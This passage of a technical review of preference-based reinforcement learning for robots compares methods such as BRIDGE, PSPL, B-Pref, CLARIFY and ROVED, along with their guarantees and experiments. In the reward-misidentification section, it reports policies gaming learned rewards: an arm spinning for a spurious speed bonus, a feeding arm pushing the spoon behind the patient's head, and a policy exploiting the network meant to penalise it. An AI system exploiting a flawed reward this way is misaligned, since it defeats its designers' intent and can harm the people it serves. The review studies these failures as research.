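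The last condition, that γ is above zero, is harmless in a small finite world but fails in a continuous one, where any exact position has probability zero. Rare events also cause problems. If a demonstrator rescues a slipping cup once in a thousand attempts, that rescue determines γ for the whole task, although rescues may be the behaviour a robot most needs to learn.

### Experiments with 2 to 30 demonstrations

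The experiments used four simulated tasks. The two small, discrete ones were StarMDP, which has five states and used 2 demonstrations, and a four-by-four grid, which used 10. Reacher used 20, and Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to run forwards, used 30. Programs provided all the demonstrations and judgments. The judging program always preferred the attempt with the higher true reward, so the labels contained none of the random errors that the theory allows for.

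BRIDGE had lower total regret on all four tasks than both the clone without further training and the online preference method by Saha, Pacchiano and Lee that BRIDGE extends. The researchers measured the regret of the policy each method currently rated best, not of the two policies it was comparing, so the charts show a slightly different quantity from the one in the bound.

The baseline also benefited from the demonstrations, although it is called "purely online". In the grid, it searched the same few dozen policies as BRIDGE plus enough random ones to make 1,000. On Reacher and Ant, both methods chose from copies of the clone with random changes to their parameters, some small and some large. The experiments therefore test whether a shorter list of candidates speeds up the search for a good one. They don't compare learning with demonstrations to learning without them, and no method used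 reinforcement learning to train a policy on the comparisons.

The filter also cannot have used the theorem's radius, which would have been too large to remove any policies in StarMDP or the grid. The formula gives a radius above 100 for StarMDP with two demonstrations, and above 30 for the grid even with 1,000. On Reacher and Ant, the filter measured the difference in average features instead of the Hellinger distance. When the researchers varied the radius on Reacher, a large one brought BRIDGE close to the baseline, and one too small raised regret by removing the good policies. A developer would have to find the right value by trial, which uses up the comparisons that the filter is supposed to save.

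The choice of pairs was also simpler than in the theory. On the continuous tasks, the algorithm compared the policy it currently rated best with a random one, ten times per round. Picking the most uncertain pair worked about as well. Similarly, random clips did no worse than carefully chosen ones in the Atari work.

In a test on the grid, the researchers replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones to simulate mistakes in the demonstrations, then recorded the share of candidate policies that stayed in the set.

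| Demonstrations | No mistakes | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean recordings, the set of candidates keeps shrinking. With 10% random actions, it stops shrinking with about two thirds of the candidates left, and with 20% it hardly shrinks at all. Each attempt lasts ten steps, so about 65% of recordings contain at least one random action at the 10% rate, and about 89% do at the 20% rate. 1,000 careless demonstrations were less useful here than 40 clean ones.

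Random mistakes at least keep the demonstrations varied. When a demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, the recordings look clean but cluster around that mistake.

### When the clone is too narrow to improve

BRIDGE searches a list of policies, which can include one that does something the clone never does. Most preference training learns from the clone's own rollouts, so it can't consider such a policy. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines what behavior the clone must include for this kind of training to work, allowing for a demonstrator who is inconsistent and suboptimal.

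Their condition is a formal version of coverage. A policy π covers the demonstrator's actions with parameter c if, in every state s and for every action a,

π(a | s) ≥ c · π_demo(a | s)

where π_demo is the demonstrator's policy. If c is 0.1, an action that the demonstrator takes in one visit out of five appears in at least one visit out of fifty under the clone. Seeing it can therefore take up to ten times as many tries. If c is 0, some of the demonstrator's actions may never appear.

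Ordinary cloning can easily assign zero probability to something the demonstrator does only occasionally. Suppose a demonstrator slows down for one tilted cup in ten, and the recordings contain five tilted cups. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the demonstrator slowed down for none of them, in which case a clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies never slows down for a tilted cup.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that cloning too few demonstrations can make it impossible to learn a good policy from the clone's own attempts. In a task they construct, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, at least half of all datasets produce a clone whose actions can't be recombined into any policy within ε of the demonstrator's reward. When ε is 0.001, the threshold is 50 demonstrations. More rollouts of the clone don't help. In one of two versions of the task, the expected shortfall stays at one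 half or more regardless of the number of rollouts. These are worst cases with small thresholds, so they matter most for situations that only a few demonstrations reach.

Yet the same clone is close to the best that anyone can do from demonstrations alone. The paper quotes an earlier result that its expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the order of

H²S · log(n) / n

and that no other method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. In the ten-state task, with up to one point per step, the formula gives 0.9 points out of 10 at 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring an unknown constant. This is an awkward comparison for BRIDGE. Its bound on regret per comparison shrinks as 1/√n at best, while the clone's shortfall shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. If the demonstrator really is optimal, as BRIDGE assumes, then with enough demonstrations plain cloning has the stronger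 guarantee, and the comparisons are hardly needed.

The proposed remedy keeps the clone's performance but widens its choice of actions where the data are thin. Instead of copying the recorded frequencies, the policy averages over all the demonstrators who could plausibly have produced the recordings. In the simplest case, with a uniform prior over the demonstrator's action probabilities, this average is

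(times the action was recorded + 1) / (visits to the state + number of actions)

If there are two possible actions and the demonstrator set all five tilted cups down fast, slowing down gets a probability of 1/7, or 14%. After 500 such cups, the probability falls to 1/502, or 0.2%. The policy therefore copies the demonstrator more closely in situations with more demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their version covers the demonstrator's actions and performs no worse than the ordinary clone. They also built it into diffusion policies, where it needs only supervised training, and report significantly better results after reinforcement learning in simulation and on real robots.

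That reinforcement learning used reward labels, not preferences from people or programs. But learning from comparisons needs coverage at least as much. If the cup lands slowly in one rollout out of 200, only about one random pair in 100 lets a judge compare a slow landing with a fast one. The same problem arose in *Bleeding Edge*, where the agent seldom ran to the right-hand launch pad.

A wider clone carries a risk of damage that the theorem on average performance doesn't account for. A physical robot that tries an unfamiliar action in an unfamiliar situation can break a cup, and BRIDGE restricts its search partly to avoid such attempts.

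### Starting from old comparisons instead of demonstrations

A developer may have a store of old comparisons and no demonstrations from a known expert. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study how to add new comparisons to such a store. They measure simple regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of the best one, without counting poor attempts along the way. This measure suits a simulator, or a laboratory where failures do little harm, better than it suits a robot in someone's kitchen.

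The PSPL algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights and another over the dynamics, both based on the old comparisons. In each round, it samples two guesses from these distributions, computes the best policy for each and runs both policies once. The judge then picks the better attempt. The two guesses tend to differ while the algorithm is uncertain, which makes the comparison informative, and they converge on the same policy as it learns.

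For the analysis, the paper also builds a first policy from the old comparisons. For each action at each state and time step, it subtracts the number of rejected attempts that contained the action from the number of preferred attempts that did. An action that appears in 30 preferred and 12 rejected attempts gets a net count of 18. Where the evidence is strong enough, the policy picks the action with the highest net count.

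With N old comparisons and K new ones, the bound on simple regret is roughly proportional to

√( q · S²AH³ / K ), where q = 2exp(−N(1 + e)²) + exp(−N(1 − e)³/4)

and e is a limit on the judge's error rate. New comparisons reduce the regret slowly, as 1/√K, but old ones reduce it exponentially. For the ten-state task, with 100 old comparisons, 100 new ones and e at 0.2, the full formula limits the shortfall to about 0.4 points out of 10. BRIDGE's theorem needs half a million demonstrations before it rules out a single policy in the same task.

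The result looks too good, because neither the number of states nor the quality of coverage appears in q. With 1,000 states, 200 old comparisons and 100 new ones, the formula gives a shortfall of at most 0.06 points. But 200 pairs of ten-step attempts contain at most 4,000 visits, and there are 10,000 combinations of state and time step, so the old data must miss most of them. Agnihotri and colleagues write that low visit counts weaken the guarantee, and they assume that every state has some chance of being reached, but neither the visit counts nor that chance enters the formula. The bound probably needs a further condition on coverage before anyone could use it to set a labelling budget.

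In tests of PSPL, a simulated judge compared attempts at two standard problems, swimming up a river against the current and driving an underpowered car up a hill. PSPL had lower regret than two earlier preference methods. One of these, the method by Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, started without the old comparisons because it cannot use them. PSPL also did better than two direct fitting methods that learned only from fixed data, which supports collecting fresh comparisons. Another test, on image generation, used a public collection of human preferences.

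The model of the judge has one parameter for how consistently judges follow their own opinion and another for how close that opinion is to the true reward. In the simulations, raising either one reduced regret substantially. Adding old comparisons also helped when the judge was only moderately consistent. PSPL requires known or estimated values of both parameters to set the weight of the old comparisons.

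## How errors in the rankings mislead the policy

Human judges make more kinds of errors than PSPL's two-parameter model of the judge can represent. They misread a clip, remember its end better than its beginning, or want something different from other judges. A reward model can also be wrong even when every label is correct. Researchers usually simulate these faults one at a time, with a program as the judge, to find out which do the most damage.

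### Judges with one fault each

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a judging program whose faults they could switch on separately. It reads the true reward r at every step and follows the Bradley-Terry model, with each segment's score equal to

β · Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t, summed over the H steps of the segment

When β is very large, the judge almost always picks the segment with the higher sum, and when β is 0, it picks at random. If γ is below 1, early steps count less toward the sum.

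| Judge | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the segment with more reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1, so it errs often on close pairs and seldom on clear ones |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the pair |
| Skip | declines if both segments earn under a tenth of the policy's current average |
| Equal | calls a pair equal if the rewards differ by less than that amount |
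| Myopic | γ = 0.9, so the last 7 of 50 steps carry over half the weight |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two simulated walking robots and two MetaWorld arm tasks. The policies started from unsupervised exploration, not from a clone. Both algorithms often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic judges but did well with the Skip and Equal judges. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than the Oracle, which has to pick a winner even when the difference is negligible.

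The Stochastic judge behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so its errors should average out with enough labels, and the harm probably came from having too few. The Mistake judge breaks the assumption because it is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a close one. Lee and colleagues tried to protect the reward model by setting the target probability for the judge's choice to 0.95 instead of 1, much as Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% random answers. This barely helped, because the allowance is the same for every label and so doesn't identify the wrong ones.

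People resemble the Stochastic judge more than the Mistake judge. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of segments from three simulated tasks and varied the gap in true reward between the two segments. As the gap widened, people skipped fewer pairs and agreed with the true reward more often.

But none of the judges in *B-Pref* consistently prefers something other than the true reward, whereas the Atari contractors did in Pong and Breakout. More labels would correct for random mistakes, but they would only reinforce a consistent preference like the contractors'.

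### Accurate reward models that score the wrong feature

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, removed the judge's errors and still got bad policies. Their three simulated tasks were Reacher (the two-jointed arm from the BRIDGE experiments), an arm that feeds a patient with a spoon, and one that scratches a patient's itch. They recorded an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise added to its actions, and a program compared the recordings by their true reward. The training set had 52,326 comparisons, the number of pairs among 324 recordings, and the test set had 1,770 comparisons among 60 other recordings.

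| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning did optimize the learned reward. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter was more successful at the task. In feeding, for example, the scores were 277 and 124.

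In the feeding task, a reward model can pass the test and still be wrong. Nearly all the recorded arms approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the reward model has learned minus the signed distance, which is negative behind the mouth.

| Spoon position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
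| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

The two rewards rank every pair of positions in front of the face the same way, so a test on similar recordings can't distinguish them. The policy Tien and colleagues trained moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even beyond it.

On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model assigned a small reward to speed. The policy could spin the arm much faster than in any recording, until the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for missing the target. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input improved the policy drastically. Removing features didn't help in feeding, because the reward model needs the distance to the mouth. In scratching, the policy improved greatly only when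 the input included a signal that a scratch had occurred.

The reward model's input also has to include whatever the judge bases the rankings on. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it couldn't. Without that information, the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.

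When Tien and colleagues simulated four faulty judges, much like those in *B-Pref*, policy performance fell sharply while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With two of the judges, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. A developer therefore can't choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, at least when those pairs come from the same recordings as the training data.

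These policies learned from scratch, on labels collected in advance. Starting from a clone and collecting fresh comparisons should both help, because the judge would soon see the spoon behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for leaving the range of the recordings, but performance got even worse. The penalty relied on a second network to estimate how far the policy had strayed, and the policy exploited that network too. The KL penalty against a clone doesn't have this weakness when it can be calculated directly from the two policies' probabilities.

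### Benchmarks on which a constant reward works

Conversely, a useless reward can look good in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from fixed recordings and can't try anything new. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in D4RL, a widely used collection of such recordings, with zero or a constant. In many of the tasks, the policy did about as well as with the true reward, or better. So a good score in those tasks isn't evidence that the policy learned anything from the preference labels.

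*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) reports the same effect even with the true rewards reversed, and attributes it to two causes. First, offline algorithms are designed to be pessimistic about actions that are rare in the recordings, so the policy learns to stay in situations the recordings cover. Second, the recordings are biased towards reasonable behaviour. For example, suppose recordings of a walking robot stop whenever it falls. No data show what happens after a fall, so a pessimistic algorithm trains the policy to avoid falling whatever the reward, and a robot that keeps moving without falling will probably walk.

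*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), apparently an earlier version of the study by Shin and colleagues, lists the tasks in which uninformative rewards cut performance by more than 25%. They are two mazes, a traffic-merging simulation, a running robot with random recordings and a set of kitchen tasks. The list doesn't include hopping or two-legged walking robots, which Hejna and colleagues used to test CPL with human labels. CPL's scores in those tests may therefore depend more on the quality of the recordings than on the labels.

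Shin and colleagues found that the reward matters when the recordings vary widely or cover several tasks. In one of the harder tests they designed, the recordings show a simulated robot travelling between random points in a small maze, and a person prefers segments that go counter-clockwise, a direction that a constant reward could not specify. The trained policy circled the whole maze repeatedly, though no recording contained a full lap.

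Anyone testing a preference method on fixed recordings can check what the labels added by training once more with a constant reward. With a KL penalty and rollouts of equal length, a constant reward multiplies the probability of every action by the same factor, so the best policy is the clone itself. In that case, comparing the preference-trained policy with the clone is enough.

### Judges who want different things

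Labels can also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60% of the labels prefer a short path across a grey area and 40% prefer a detour around it. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, as if a single judge mildly preferred the short path. If the clone takes each path half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy then takes the short path 98% of the time, even though only 60% of the labels prefer it.

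Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, tested this situation in a simulation where a point-like robot travels to a goal. They cloned demonstrations that reflected two preferences, then tuned the clone for two judges, which were programs with known reward functions. Both judges rewarded short paths, but only one also rewarded avoiding the grey areas.

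SDPO moves probability from one rollout to another only if every judge ranks the second at least as high. Suppose the clone sometimes cuts across the grey area, sometimes goes around it, and sometimes wanders across it. Both judges rank wandering last, so the policy can wander less and take either of the other paths more. It can't shift probability from the detour to the short cut, because one judge ranks the short cut lower. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the clone under any reward that fits either judge's ranking.

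The table gives the change in each judge's reward, in standard deviations of the clone's reward, and how often that judge preferred the tuned policy's rollout to the clone's.

| Method | Judge 1: reward | Judge 2: reward | Judge 1: preferred | Judge 2: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix of the true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | 79% | 36% |
| Self-play on preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 | 97% | 41% |
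| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | 69% | 72% |

The first method used the judges' true rewards, so errors in a learned reward can't explain why the second judge lost out. SDPO was the only method that improved the policy for both judges. It gave up some overall gain to do so, improving an equal mixture of the two rewards by 1.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for self-play.

SDPO's rule also lets any judge block a change. This is manageable with two consistent programs, but with 20 people, few changes would satisfy everyone. And because the rule can't distinguish an error from a difference in taste, one careless ranking could block a change that all of them want.

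### Asking questions that people can answer

Many algorithms have the judge compare pairs of segments on which several reward models disagree. In *B-Pref*, choosing pairs this way worked better than choosing them at random on the four-legged robot, even though the Equal judge called more of the pairs equal. A program can always calculate which segment earned more reward, but pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to Hejna and Sadigh's human judge.

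Mu and colleagues' method, CLARIFY, selects pairs of segments that a person can tell apart. A network turns each segment into a list of numbers that serves as its position. Training moves two segments apart if the judge could choose between them and closer together if the judge skipped the pair. The method then favours new pairs at distances where the judge could usually choose between earlier pairs.

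In the main tests, a program judged the pairs and skipped any whose rewards differed by less than half the average reward for a segment of that length. The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, Shin and colleagues' method, which selects pairs by disagreement. The first three results are success rates and the last is a total reward.

| Task | Clear pairs, OPRL | Clear pairs, CLARIFY | Result, OPRL | Result, CLARIFY | Result, true reward |
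|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 32% | 76% | 57% | 78% | 77% |
| Hammer a nail | 13% | 63% | 15% | 27% | 72% |
| Sweep into a hole | 26% | 69% | 61% | 68% | 79% |
| Walk on two legs | 16% | 47% | 646 | 796 | 830 |

People then judged pairs for the walking robot, with 100 labels in each of three runs. They agreed with the true reward on 87% of CLARIFY's pairs and 67% of OPRL's. CLARIFY's policy earned 421 and OPRL's earned 266. OPRL's 67% is below the roughly 75% agreement at which Hejna and Sadigh's method stopped working, though their task was different. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which told people to look for an upright posture.

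Choosing only the clearest pairs can make the policy worse. When Mu and colleagues selected pairs only from the distances with the highest share of clear answers, success at turning the dial fell from 78% to 61%, probably because the pairs had become too similar to one another. Easy pairs also show mainly coarse distinctions. Once a robot arm reliably sets the cup down, its remaining faults are in rollouts that look much alike, and CLARIFY tends to avoid pairing those.

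*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sorts the policy's attempts into a tree of similar behaviours. The user picks two groups, watches the videos side by side, moves any that don't belong, and says which group is better. In a simulation study, the final policies earned 69% more reward than with ordinary pairs, and in a separate evaluation, experts gave 87% more preferences. But several of those preferences can come from a single answer, so if the user misses a bad attempt in the better group, that answer can produce several wrong labels.

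### Letting a program answer first

In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) save the judge's time by having a fast image-and-text model label every pair of segments first. For an instruction such as "open the door", the model scores how well each image matches the words and labels the segment with the higher total as better. Their method, ROVED, then checks each label against the reward model's current prediction.

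1. If the reward model finds the label plausible, the software keeps it.
2. If the reward model gives the label a probability below about 0.001, the software reverses it.
3. If the probability is in between, the pair counts as uncertain, and a more reliable judge, the oracle, labels a limited number of such pairs.

The oracle's answers also train a few added layers of the image-and-text model. Without this training, success rose at first and later fell. The arm did not learn the tasks from the fast model's scores alone.

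ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels on most of eight MetaWorld tasks. It needed 64% fewer labels for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When the fast model had already adapted to a related task, ROVED needed as few as 2,500 labels where PEBBLE needed 25,000. At the Atari team's estimate of 750 labels an hour, labeling for the new task would take just over three hours instead of 33.

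Ghosh and colleagues write that the oracle may be a person but describe no human labellers. In one set of tests with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED needed half as many answers from it as a method that relied on Gemini alone. The savings could be smaller with people. ROVED sends the oracle the uncertain pairs, and if these resemble the pairs OPRL selects, people will skip many and get others wrong. A developer could let people skip these pairs, as CLARIFY does, but would then have fewer labels where they would help the reward model most.

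The program's answers are also only as good as their agreement with people's. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement for eight vision-language models, which chose the better of two simulated robot videos. Three people judged the same 200 pairs, and their majority vote was the reference. On the LIBERO benchmark, the models agreed with the vote 78% to 87% of the time, averaging 83%. In a simulator matched to a real humanoid, they agreed 88.5% to 93% of the time. The paper gives an average of 91.9% for that simulator, but its eight figures average 90.9%.

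The higher agreement is probably because the pairs were easier to judge. On the humanoid's tasks, the best policies succeeded about 65% of the time and the worst about 2%, and in some failed attempts the robot barely moved. Wang and colleagues used the models to rank finished policies, whereas preference training compares attempts by a single policy. Those attempts are usually more alike, so agreement would probably be lower. When the researchers swapped the order of the two videos, the models still chose the same video in 91.5% of cases, with a slight bias towards the first when the two were nearly tied.

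### Ranking rollouts by added noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduces D-REX, a method that needs no one to rank the rollouts. It clones a demonstrator, runs the clone with different amounts of random noise, and ranks rollouts with less noise higher. A reward model fitted to this ranking assigns higher reward to whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases. Reinforcement learning on that reward can produce a policy better than the demonstrator.

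D-REX's ranking is right only if adding noise makes the clone worse on average. That is plausible for the task as a whole, since an arm that moves at random seldom gets a cup onto the table, but it needn't hold for every part of the task. Suppose the demonstrator always bangs the cup down. The clone does the same in nine out of ten rollouts without noise, but in only two out of ten with heavy noise, because the arm rarely reaches the table. Banging is then more common in the higher-ranked rollouts, so the reward model may learn to reward it. D-REX can train away occasional slips, because they become more common with noise, but it may strengthen a fault that the demonstrator repeats every time.

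Adding noise also makes movements jerky, so a reward model could rank the rollouts by smoothness alone. The NotYourRL team suspected this kind of shortcut in Minecraft. Correct labels wouldn't solve every problem. Tien and colleagues also made their feeding recordings by adding noise, and too few of them showed the spoon behind the patient's head.
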